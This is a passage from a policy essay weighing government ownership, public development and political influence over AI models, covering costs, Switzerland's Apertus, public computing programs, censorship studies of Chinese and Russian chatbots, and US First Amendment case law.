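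These examples show that government ownership doesn't always ruin companies, but not that Washington could own companies as successfully. Both countries are small, rich and comparatively free of corruption, and Equinor profits from some of the world's most valuable oil fields. A promise not to interfere is also easy to break. Shleifer and Vishny describe governments in French Africa that gave managers of state companies contracts rewarding efficiency, then often abandoned them when the managers began laying people off. Trump's call to Nvidia's board, made when the government owned none of the company, suggests that an American promise would be easy to break too.

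### The defense industry

The defense companies that Bloomberg cites as a warning are mostly privately owned, and Hart and colleagues would keep them private. But they depend heavily on one buyer. If the government is the only possible customer for a fighter jet, the maker needs political support for the program, which it can win by spreading suppliers across many congressional districts. Once the government has chosen a maker, it may have few alternatives if costs rise. Many defense contracts reimburse a company's costs and add a fee, which weakens the incentive to save money.

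AI developers sell mostly to businesses and consumers, who can switch to a rival, and a government stake wouldn't change that. The defense comparison would become more relevant if the government became the main buyer of frontier AI, whether or not it owned any shares.

Even heavy government funding doesn't have to follow the defense model. Lockwood (2024) points out in *A critique of the call for public AI* that the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy have their own successful ways of funding national-scale infrastructure.

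### From steel mills to AI

*The government has no business in AI*, a Washington Examiner article, argues that the government shouldn't own AI companies any more than it should own a steel mill. The comparison is weakest on jobs. In Shleifer and Vishny's theory, state-owned companies waste money mainly by employing too many people. An old steel mill may employ thousands of people in one town, while AI developers have few employees relative to their value. Hiring unneeded staff would cost little compared with a data center.

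Politicians could ask AI companies for other favors. Italian governments had state companies build plants in the south, where the ruling party was strong, and a government that controlled an AI developer could choose data center sites the same way. French politicians preferred the Concorde, a supersonic airliner, to a jet with a broader market. An American government might similarly favor an impressive model over a useful one.

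Banks are probably a better comparison for AI developers than steel mills. Dinç argues that politicians find banks especially easy to misuse because outsiders can't easily judge whether a loan was sound, and its cost may not appear for years. A bank also lends to every industry, so it can do favors almost anywhere. Frontier AI has all of these features. A developer could give a favored industry cheap access to its models or put off expensive safety work until after an election, and outsiders would find this much harder to detect than idle workers at a steel mill.

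## Whether a government could build and run its own models

A government that wants public control of AI could leave OpenAI and its rivals privately owned and train its own model. It would avoid the constitutional fight over taking shares, and it wouldn't own part of the companies it regulates. Critics mainly object that a government would pay too much, fail to hire good engineers and finish with a model that is already out of date.

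Jeremy Nighohossian made this case for the Competitive Enterprise Institute in June, in reply to the writer Ezra Klein's proposal for a government-developed model. Lockwood makes a better-informed version of it, having worked on government supercomputers as a contractor before moving into the AI infrastructure business. He was answering *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 report from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator that proposed that the government own and operate cloud computing, data and models.

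### The cost of keeping up

Nighohossian says a public model would be "enormously expensive" but gives almost no figures. The available figures support his claim. After first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put the planned 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at about $725 billion.

| Spending | Approximate amount per year |
|---|---|
| Four technology companies, capital projects | $725 billion |
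| All federal research and development, about half of it for defense | $200 billion |
| National Science Foundation | $9 billion |
| Energy Department's Office of Science | $8 billion |

The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat. The companies' total includes Amazon's warehouses and the data centers that the companies rent to customers, and a single AI developer needs much less. The government could also spend far more than its science agencies do now. It spends about $7 trillion a year, so a public developer with a budget of $50 billion would add about 0.7% to that. But that developer would cost more than five times as much as the National Science Foundation, and Congress would have to keep funding it every year for it to stay near the frontier.

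Schneier's 2023 *On the Need for an AI Public Option* put the computing cost of training a competitive model at more than $100 million, which Congress could have found within one agency's budget. The cost of competing has since risen so much that the same proposal now requires either a new national program or a more modest model.

Politics would raise the price further. Nighohossian expects members of Congress to fight over which districts get the data centers, or to keep them out of their own. He also expects future administrations to insist on union labor or American-made equipment, much as the government attached extra conditions to its chip subsidies. Such conditions would make a public data center slower and more expensive to build than a private one, though they might be worth the cost. The government could avoid some of the delay and expense by renting computers.

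### Pay

Lockwood thinks hiring would be a bigger obstacle than money. The main federal pay scale has a maximum of just under $200,000, though agencies can pay some specialists more. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, about 500 times that maximum. Few engineers get such offers, but Lockwood estimates that even ordinary competitive pay would exceed the president's $400,000 salary.

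The Vanderbilt report raised the possibility of "more affordable mission-driven staff". Lockwood says he believes in the mission more than most people in the industry do, but he calls the idea absurd. He thinks higher salaries wouldn't be enough, because ambitious people also dislike an employer that decides by consensus and rarely fires anyone for poor work. If the government trained its own experts instead, many would leave once they learned what companies would pay them.

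His argument is strongest for a project that needs the best researchers in the world. Switzerland has shown that a less ambitious public project can find staff. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the latest Swiss public model, lists a core team of 23 people, all from two universities, and dozens of other contributors. Many researchers will accept a university salary to work on a large model whose methods they can publish, which private developers now rarely allow.

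### Five years for a supercomputer

In August 2019, the Energy Department announced a $600 million contract for El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The laboratory dedicated the machine in January 2025, almost five and a half years later. An engineer at the Swiss company Artificialy said in SWI swissinfo.ch's *Das Schweizer KI-Modell Apertus nach einem Jahr* that the AI field moves on every three months. At that pace, developers would have gone through more than 20 rounds of models between the contract announcement and the dedication.

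The Aurora supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory took almost ten years to complete. Intel won the contract in 2015 and was supposed to deliver in 2018, but it abandoned the chip it had planned to use, and the Department of Energy had to accept a new design.

Lockwood defends the laboratories, saying their computers are often late because they order technology that nobody has built before. A government that wanted to train a language model could buy chips already on sale. Elon Musk's xAI did so in 2024 and says it had its first large cluster in Memphis running after 122 days.

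Training can also be quick once a suitable computer exists. Switzerland trained Apertus on Alps, a national supercomputer that was already open to scientists. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign that began in early 2025 and ended with the model's release that September. The main run took about three months and used up to 4,096 of the machine's 10,752 graphics processors.

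The preparations went less smoothly. When the team crawled the web to check which sites had opted out of AI training, internet providers mistook the traffic for a cyberattack, and the supercomputing center risked having its addresses blocked. Preparing the text put so much load on shared storage that other scientists temporarily had trouble reaching their files. Engineers also had to write new code for the processors because the model's design didn't work with the standard software. A private developer with a cluster built only for AI would have had fewer of these problems.

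Lockwood wrote in 2024 that he would love to see a government laboratory with one of the world's ten largest supercomputers train a trillion-parameter model to completion, instead of running it for a few steps and publishing a paper. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training.) The Swiss met part of this challenge. They finished training their models on Alps, which ranked in the top ten, but the larger model has 70 billion parameters.

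He also asks what would happen to a public AI cluster when Congress can't pass a budget. The shutdown in the autumn of 2025 lasted 43 days. Leaving 100,000 processors idle for that long, at $2 an hour each, would waste about $206 million, and the developers' rivals would keep working. Congress could prevent this by funding the project several years ahead or by hiring a contractor with enough cash to continue.

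### Healthcare.gov, the Manhattan Project and the laboratories

The Competitive Enterprise Institute cites Healthcare.gov, the federal health-insurance website that failed when it opened in October 2013. Only six people enrolled on the first day, although the government had had more than three years to prepare. Private contractors wrote most of the software, so the government's failure was in managing them. The health department's inspector general later blamed a lack of clear leadership, which delayed decisions and kept officials from seeing how badly the project was going.

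A small rescue team, including engineers from Silicon Valley, had the site working for most users within two months, and more than five million people had signed up through it by the following spring. The case also supports the Vanderbilt report's argument that a government needs its own technical staff, at least to judge what contractors sell it. Lockwood rejects the comparison because running an ordinary website requires much less specialized knowledge than leading in AI.

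Advocates of public AI prefer to cite the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb in less than three years. It cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money, and the four technology companies planned to spend about 20 times as much in 2026 alone. The government also had advantages that it wouldn't have with AI. It was at war, it could ignore normal purchasing rules, and it didn't have to compete with company salaries for nuclear physicists. Even then, it relied on DuPont to build the plutonium reactors and on the University of California to run the laboratory at Los Alamos.

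Lockwood generalizes from such cases that the government innovates well when companies see no profit in the work, as with nuclear weapons and the moon landing. AI already attracts plenty of commercial interest. The Human Genome Project is an exception. Its publicly funded scientists raced the company Celera to read human DNA, and both announced their drafts together in 2000. But the public scientists had a head start of several years and needed far less money than a frontier AI developer does.

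In *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation* (The Hill, 2023), James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform blames the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the wartime bomb program in 1946, for putting weapons ahead of electricity and lying about the dangers of its tests. His example is a good warning about a public agency with a military mission.

His other examples are weaker. He says the Defense Department delayed the internet by as much as 17 years by restricting who could join ARPANET, the network it had funded since the 1960s, until a common language connected the separate networks in 1983. But the department had also paid to develop that language. He also contrasts Samuel Langley, who spent the modern equivalent of $1.6 million of public money on a flying machine that fell into the Potomac, with the Wright brothers, who succeeded nine days later on about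 $70,000. In AI, private companies have the bigger budgets, so the comparison would fit better if a small team found a much cheaper way to train a frontier model.

The national laboratories are the most useful precedent. The Energy Department owns them, but universities and companies run nearly all of them under contract, and their employees aren't on the federal pay scale. When Congress failed to pass a budget, Lockwood's employer kept paying him. The contractors buy their computers from companies such as HPE. Lockwood thinks this arrangement has worked for decades because it lets the government set a scientific goal without making chips or hiring every engineer itself.

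The Energy Department is now trying a version of it with AI. In July it announced Genesis-Science-1, a model for scientific computing, with the start-up Arcee AI (2026). Arcee will find the computing power and train the model. The laboratories will supply data, design tests and judge the results, and anyone will be able to download the finished model. This arrangement avoids most of the objections about hiring and procurement, but it gives the government less control over the training than it would have if it did the work itself.

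### A model that doesn't have to lead

All these objections are much weaker if the government doesn't try to match OpenAI. Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders propose a public option that would compete with private models much as the US Postal Service competes with private carriers.

Under their plan, federal agencies would decide how to train the model, what data to use and who could access the model. The government wouldn't have to own chip factories, data centers or the products that other people built with the model. They admit that the model might be worse than private ones and improve more slowly, because it would face more ethical scrutiny and less competition, but they think wider access would be worth that. They considered having the government buy or license a private model instead, but rejected this because the public still couldn't see or control how the company had trained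 it.

Schneier, in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, hopes a public model would also improve private ones by setting "a baseline of price, quality, and ethical development practices" that companies would have to match. Suppose a town wants to translate its documents and a free public model does it well enough. A company can then charge only for what its own model does better. But if the town wants an AI agent to rewrite its tax software and the public model can't do that, the company faces no pressure from the public model. The baseline would therefore affect prices for tasks that frontier models have been able to do for some time, but have little effect on prices for the newest and most profitable tasks.

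Companies such as Meta and Alibaba already publish models that anyone can download and run. A government model that performed worse than those would add little price competition, but it could still offer things the companies don't, such as a full account of its training data or good performance in languages with few speakers.

In a June 2026 piece about the Sanders bill in Schneier on Security, the two authors argued that a public option was a better way to shape AI than owning shares. They pointed to Norway's wealth fund, whose large holdings in oil companies don't seem to have made those companies greener, and said that dependence on them had held back the Norwegian government's own climate policy. A public model wouldn't give the government a reason to want OpenAI's profits to rise, but it also wouldn't give the public a vote at OpenAI or stop the company from releasing a dangerous model.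 The two authors accept these limits and also want taxes and direct regulation.

The government would also compete with companies it regulated. It could steer its own agencies toward the public model or write rules that favored it. It would have little reason to do either if the model was free and earned nothing, though officials might still want to protect a project they had championed.

### Apertus

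Switzerland provides the best test so far. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in more than 1,000 languages. They published the model, its code and its training data, and left out text from websites that asked to be excluded, even if it had been collected before they asked.

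According to the technical report *Apertus* (2025), training the larger version took about 6 million processor-hours and 6.74 × 10^24 computing operations. The number of operations is about two-thirds of the threshold in the Sanders bill, so the bill wouldn't treat Apertus as "AI business."

The cost of the computing is uncertain because the project used a machine the country already owned. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a different open model, assumes €2 an hour for an older Nvidia processor. At that rate, the main run would have cost €12 million, but the real figure is probably higher because Alps has newer, more expensive processors. The estimate also leaves out salaries and failed experiments. The four technology companies planned to invest about €12 million every ten minutes in 2026. According to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, the wider program's first allocation was more than 10 million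 processor-hours and 20 million Swiss francs from the body that oversees the universities. That is more public money than the main run's estimated cost, but still modest compared with the companies' planned investment.

The critics were right about obsolescence if Apertus is compared with the best models. The Artificialy engineer estimated that it was about two years behind the best American models when it was released, and some early users called it unusable. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can interpret images and sound. It can also reason at greater length, which raised the smaller model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. Xu and colleagues report that the smaller model follows instructions better than every model they compared it with, including private companies' models. But the larger model remains well behind downloadable models of similar size in programming, mathematics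 and logic, according to SWI swissinfo.ch.

Apertus is a poor test of how good a government-built model could be, because its developers chose to exclude a lot of useful data and had only a small fraction of a frontier developer's money. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told SWI swissinfo.ch that true openness reduces performance somewhat because it means leaving out such data. A better-funded public project with looser rules about data would presumably do better, but it would lose part of what makes Apertus different.

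Public development hasn't made Apertus unusually safe. On HarmBench, a test of how readily a model produces harmful material, the larger version of Apertus 1.0 scored 31.9, where lower is better. Meta's similarly sized Llama 3.3 scored 38.8, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 10.6. The developers of Apertus filtered its training data and left further protection to the organizations that run the model. They didn't try to make it resist determined misuse, because anyone who downloads an open model can train its safeguards away.

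By September 2026, users had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, and its community manager knew of at least 70 outside projects that ran it and over 100 adapted versions. He acknowledged that downloads overstate use. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider, according to CSCS (2026), and researchers at EPFL have used it to build medical models. A news outlet in Basel uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves.

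In Zurich, the digital agency Liip runs an AI service that answers residents' questions about the city, and it has tested Apertus on an open-source version of the service. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* says that the main version, which already ran on OpenAI, switched to a newer OpenAI model at about the same time. Liip told SWI swissinfo.ch that it hadn't yet used Apertus for any client because the model hadn't seemed mature enough. It also found that Apertus 1.5 was still worse than commercial models at sticking to its sources.

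The Swiss developers publish Apertus, but other organizations mostly have to run it, so it is not a service in the way a post office is. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) announced 115,000 processor-hours to offer the model to the public, about 2% of what the training took. A government that wanted to serve a large part of its population would have to pay for computing every day, and the bill would grow as more people used the model.

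Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Such a model isn't enough for people who want public AI as a safeguard against dangerous systems. The Vanderbilt report argued that public employees should build frontier models so that they could study the risks themselves. A model two years behind wouldn't pose the newest risks. Lockwood thinks the government would learn more by working with the companies.

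### Public computing

Most public projects outside Switzerland provide computers or access to existing models. The US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers and teachers computing time, data and software, much of it donated by technology companies. A task force created by Congress had recommended spending $2.6 billion on it. Schneier objected that this would mostly benefit the big technology companies and wouldn't create any public ownership or oversight of AI.

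Argonne runs a similar service on a smaller scale. *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community* (Jamison, 2026) reported that it offers scientists models from Google, Meta and OpenAI alongside some of the laboratory's own. Researchers at other national laboratories use the service for work such as predicting disruptions in fusion experiments.

California's 2025 AI safety law set up a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research and for AI in the public interest, but even the design work depends on money in the state budget. The group's report is due on 1 January 2027, and California would still have to pay for the cluster and build it after that.

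The European Union has promised more money. In February 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced processors, which public and private investors would pay for together. European leaders have also talked of a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva, and in November 2025 the EU launched a much smaller pilot called RAISE, with €107 million to pool computing, data and researchers. CERN is an encouraging model for cooperation, but it had no commercial competitors, as a public AI laboratory would.

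### Which critics would accept a public project

The Competitive Enterprise Institute rejects even a modest public option. Nighohossian wants the government to use AI tools but thinks it shouldn't develop a model, just as it shouldn't develop a cellphone. He would presumably have little objection to Argonne's service when it runs other people's models. Erwin opposed public ownership of AI infrastructure in general and wanted the market to decide what to develop.

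Lockwood objects more narrowly to a separate government AI industry, and he doubts that a public model could "complement" private ones rather than compete with them poorly. But he supports public computing through the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, so he is more sympathetic to the research resource and perhaps to Genesis-Science-1. Schneier and Nathan Sanders have the opposite complaint about such programs. They would welcome the computers but want public institutions to decide how to train the model.

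## Government influence over what AI systems say

A public body that trains its own model, as the Swiss universities did, decides what the model learns and how it answers. Bloomberg fears that a government could gain similar power over private models by owning part of the companies that make them. He writes that free-speech activists are already warning about this, but he doesn't name any.

NetChoice's *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization* fits his description best. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, calls a federal stake a "backdoor remote control over the outputs" of AI models. Thierer warned of "speech meddling" in R Street's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI*, and Truth on the Market's *Don’t Put the Government on the Cap Table* makes a similar argument. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) is better known for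 defending free speech, but its warnings about AI mostly concern laws and official pressure, which can affect a company's models whoever owns it.

### How an owner's wishes reach an answer

Suppose a government holds half the votes in an AI company and wants the company's chatbot to describe the president's tariffs more favorably. It couldn't edit every answer, so it would have to change how the company makes or runs the model. It would start with the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. If the directors picked a chief executive who already wanted the change, nobody would have to order it.

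The managers could then change the training data. A language model learns by predicting text, so removing or repeating certain kinds of text changes how it answers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a defensible use of this method. Russian law suppresses one side of the debate on subjects such as gay rights, so the Latvian company Tilde filtered Russian-language text to keep state propaganda out of its model. A government could use the same method to remove criticism of itself, but the change would take effect only after a new model was trained.

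Changing the later stages of training costs less than changing the earlier ones. In these later stages, developers show the model examples of good answers, then reward it for answers that people prefer or that fit a set of written values. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models and found that most scored left of center. He then showed that a modest amount of politically slanted training text could move a model to a chosen political position.

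OpenAI and Anthropic publish the written statements of values they use in training. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) expect politicians to target these documents because a staffer could mark one up without understanding how training works.

A developer can change a model's behavior within hours by editing its system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. The developer can also add a filter, a separate program that blocks certain questions or answers.

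| Where the answer can change | Shareholder with votes | Regulator | Large customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors and managers | Elects directors | Seldom has a say | Has no say |
| Training data | Acts through the managers | Can ban or require sources | Can pay for a special model |
| Example answers and written values | Acts through the managers | Can set rules and test the results | Can refuse to buy |
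| Standing instructions | Acts through the managers | Can set rules | Often adds its own |
| Filters | Acts through the managers | Can require them | Often adds its own |

A regulator usually has to publish a rule, which a company can challenge in court, while a shareholder with enough votes can influence every step in private. The government may not need votes to have influence. Huddleston and DeHaven think a company with a government investor might change what it tells users for fear of losing its favored status, though a company that depends on government contracts has the same fear.

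### China's rules and the owners of its developers

China controls what chatbots say about politics mainly through regulation. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must make their models uphold "core socialist values" and keep them from producing content that harms the nation's image or undermines its unity. They must also pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that 238 services completed the required filing in 2024. After an enforcement campaign in 2025, the internet regulator announced that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters.

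Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were also false. One answer called Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, a Japanese scientist.

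Pan and Xu's results suggest that Chinese companies deliberately restrict their models' political answers. If the models refused only because they learned from censored text, they should have answered far more freely in English. They did refuse less often in English, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models was also much narrower on 30 less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove that the rules caused the refusals, and most of the models they tested date from 2023.

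The state doesn't own most of the companies behind these models. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, Baidu has shareholders around the world, and BaiChuan began as a private start-up. ChatGLM, which came out of a state university, refused least often, probably in part because the version tested predates the 2023 rules.

Two Russian models allow a rough comparison between a state-controlled developer and a private one. GigaChat comes from Sberbank, in which the state owns just over half the shares, while YandexGPT comes from a privately owned company. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that both had very high refusal rates when asked about political figures in Russian. Private ownership didn't prevent YandexGPT from refusing these questions, though two companies are too few to measure the effect of ownership.

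Bloomberg could reply that the Chinese government buys shares too. *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*, an editorial reprinted in Hindustan Times, points out that the Chinese government holds golden shares in major technology companies, which give the Communist Party special votes and vetoes. The government presumably wouldn't need these shares if regulation gave it all the control it wanted. Ownership could also matter more in the United States than in China, because the First Amendment would prevent American regulators from imposing rules like China's.

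### State media in the training data

A government can influence a model without owning or regulating its developer. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Chinese state news gets into American companies' models.

Researchers searched the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset, for long passages that matched news the government had scripted or curated. They found matches in 1.64% of the documents, about 41 times the number that come from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would miss most of them.

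Waight and colleagues then gave an older Meta model, Llama 2, extra training on scripted news. After only 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. Asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the retrained model answered no and cited the country's "people's democracy".

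Commercial models show a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 described China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mostly within their borders, commercial models described governments more favorably when those governments had more control over the media. This result is only a correlation, and the original tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, has since found that newer models complete phrases from state media even more often.

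The problem may be worse in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million state-media articles and estimates that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. State-media articles also affect the answers of models that search for information while responding, so a government can influence a model even after its training ends.

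Tang (2026) reported in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments had done this deliberately. Tang also described a test in which Meta's Oversight Board gave ten commercial models seven kinds of political request. Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet criticizing Trump or King Charles, but not one criticizing the leaders of China or Thailand. The board couldn't determine why, but the cause might be training data or the companies' worries about legal liability.

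### What American officials may demand

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. An AI developer may therefore give its chatbot a political slant, but Congress generally can't order the developer to adopt a different one. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized. McMullan and Frazier argue that a law dictating the political content of a developer's written values would raise a similar First Amendment problem. They think Congress could still require a developer to publish those values.

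The courts have not settled whether a model's answers are protected speech. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that they are. The law professor Peter Salib disagrees because he thinks nobody communicates when a model produces text. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. FIRE warns that if other courts deny protection, officials could mandate answers instead of applying pressure.

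Governments already press AI companies over what their models say. In 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, targeted several companies whose chatbots had ranked Trump poorly on antisemitism, suggesting that the answers might violate state consumer law, according to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy that could treat a company as deceiving consumers if its model gave "ideologically motivated distortions" without a clear disclaimer. Several digital-rights groups objected, according to Truthout's *Trump’s FTC Is Threatening to Punish Big Tech for “Woke AI”*. Republicans make a similar charge against the Biden administration. Hageman, in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, accuses it of pressing companies to "advance equity" in their models.

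In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may try to persuade a company but may not use threats to suppress speech they dislike. The National Rifle Association alleged that a New York financial regulator had pressured insurers to stop doing business with it and had offered to overlook their unrelated violations. The Court ruled that, if the allegations were true, the regulator had violated the First Amendment.

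Government ownership could weaken this protection. A regulator who threatens an AI company over its models' answers may break the rule in *Vullo*, but a government shareholder could influence those answers by electing new directors, without threatening anyone. This is the best argument that ownership would increase the government's power over what American models tell people.

The law might still offer some protection, because the commission in the Sanders bill would be a government body and a court could review its vote to suppress an opinion. But users would struggle to prove that the vote had changed the answers they received. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a case about official pressure on social media because the plaintiffs hadn't adequately linked that pressure to the harm they claimed. The bill would make the commission publish its votes, but not a director's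 private remarks to the chief executive.

Mchangama's *Chatbots Deserve Free Speech Rights* calls on AI companies to keep a public record of governments' attempts to influence their models. The record would be more useful if it included requests from government-appointed directors, which a company might otherwise treat as ordinary business.

### When a company counts as the government

Amtrak, the passenger railroad that Congress created, refused to display a political advertisement by the artist Michael Lebron on a billboard in New York's Penn Station. Lebron sued. Amtrak replied that it was a private company, and Congress had declared that it wasn't a government agency.

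The Supreme Court ruled in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995) that Amtrak was part of the government for First Amendment purposes, because the government had created it by a special law to pursue public goals and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors.

OpenAI wouldn't meet this test if the government owned 5% of it. The Sanders bill is a closer case because the government would hold half the votes indefinitely. But half the directors is not a majority, and Congress didn't create the companies. A federal agency had controlled the mortgage company Fannie Mae since 2008, but in 2017 a federal appeals court held that Fannie Mae wasn't part of the government, because that control was supposed to be temporary. A new public developer whose directors the president appointed would meet the test easily.

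Suppose a court treated an AI company as part of the government, and the company's chatbot wrote essays praising the president but refused to write any attacking him. A user could argue that the company had opened a service to the public and was discriminating against his opinions. The First Amendment generally forbids the government from doing that but allows private companies to, so the user would have more rights against a state-controlled chatbot than against a private one.

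The company could answer that the essays were the government's own speech. A government may take sides when it speaks for itself, so it can campaign against smoking without also promoting it. In *Shurtleff v. Boston* (2022), the Court decided whether expression was the government's by considering how governments had used that kind of expression in the past, who the public would think was speaking, and how far the government controlled the message.

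The user probably has the better argument about essays written to order. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Court refused to treat registered trademarks as government speech, partly because the government would then be endorsing contradictory messages. The same would be true of a chatbot that argues every side for different users. The company has a stronger argument about answers in the chatbot's own voice, such as its reply to a question about whether tariffs raise prices. A government interested in propaganda would care most about those answers, and the First Amendment might do little to protect them.

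The company could also avoid a lawsuit over discrimination by refusing all political requests. Lebron eventually lost his case because Amtrak had kept the billboard free of all political advertising.

A company that counted as the government would probably also lose its own free-speech rights against the federal government. A private developer can go to court if officials order it to change its AI's answers, but a part of the federal government generally can't.

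### The order against "woke AI"

The government can also influence answers as a customer. In July 2025, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as the main example of an ideology to avoid, and names no conservative equivalent. A developer may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because a model breaks these terms, the vendor has to pay for the model's removal.

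McMullan and Frazier trace the legal theory behind the order to *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court let the government fund family-planning clinics on condition that the funded programs didn't promote abortion. The government may choose what it pays for, but it has less power over what the recipient says elsewhere. In 2013 the Court ruled that the government couldn't require groups receiving AIDS funding to adopt a policy opposing prostitution.

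A developer could comply with the order by selling agencies a separate version of its model, much as the clinics could keep their funded work separate. The legal case for the order would be weaker if the only practical way to comply were to change the model that everyone uses. The order reduces that risk by letting vendors meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing information such as the system prompt.

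The government can influence AI companies even when it pays them little. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their models for $1, so they evidently wanted the business for reasons other than the payment. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began over military uses of the company's models, shows how quickly the government's purchasing power can lead to a fight over product design, as the Cato Institute warned.

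The order is at least public and applies to every vendor. A government with enough shareholder votes could seek the same changes through a company's directors, and those changes would affect ordinary users as well as federal employees.

### Private owners

Private owners also influence what AI systems say. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders wants to seize the means of information with AI* claims that the free market keeps AI honest because customers won't use a model with an agenda. Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, is a counterexample. In July 2025, its answer to a user listed misinformation among the greatest threats to Western civilization. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok's answer was low birth rates, one of his own concerns. The New York Times reported the change that September and found that edits to Grok's standing instructions had moved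 many of its answers to the right. Customers didn't prevent this, and many may have liked it.

Users who object to one model's political slant could switch to a competitor's model. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compared how 19 models judged 3,991 political figures, and found differences among American developers as well as between countries. Sanders and OpenAI both want the government to own part of every leading developer. If those stakes carried enough votes, the government could influence all of the main alternatives at once.

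Defenders of public ownership think a democratic government would be a better influence than Musk. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that public models could follow democratic values instead of corporate profit. Nighohossian of the Competitive Enterprise Institute replies that whoever holds power would choose the values. One administration might tell a government model to trust The Wall Street Journal over The New York Times, and the next might tell it the opposite. His objection depends on how much control politicians would have over the developer, and some countries have tried to limit political control over broadcasters.

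### Public broadcasters

The best-known evidence on state ownership of the press supports Bloomberg's objection. In *Who Owns the Media?* (2003), Djankov, McLiesh and colleagues identified the owners of the largest newspapers and television stations in 97 countries. On average, governments owned 29% of the newspapers and 60% of the television stations. Countries with more state ownership had less press freedom and fewer political rights, even after the researchers adjusted for income and how autocratic the governments were.

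The study can't show that state ownership caused the censorship, because a government that wants to censor the press has a reason to take it over. It also classes the BBC as state-owned, along with stations that take orders from a dictator. It is therefore better evidence of what usually accompanies state ownership than of what a carefully designed public broadcaster, or AI developer, would do.

The BBC's charter guarantees its editorial independence, and ministers choose only a minority of its board. In Germany, politicians on a board of the public broadcaster ZDF blocked a new contract for its editor-in-chief in 2009. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2014 that politicians and others close to the state could hold no more than a third of the seats on ZDF's supervisory bodies. The Sanders bill has no such limit, because it is meant to give public representatives as much power on company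 boards as their shares allow.

Governments can also take away legal independence. In 2016, a new Polish government gave a minister the power to appoint the managers of public television, which had been formally independent until then. The broadcaster soon became a mouthpiece for the ruling party.

The US Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 1967 and barred federal officials from controlling it. No party could hold more than five of the nine seats on its board, a limit much like the one in the Sanders bill. In 2025, after Trump accused public broadcasters of bias, Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already promised the corporation, which then began to shut down. A public AI developer would be even easier to threaten this way, because staying near the frontier could cost tens of billions of dollars a year.

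## Concentrated state power and the safety case for it

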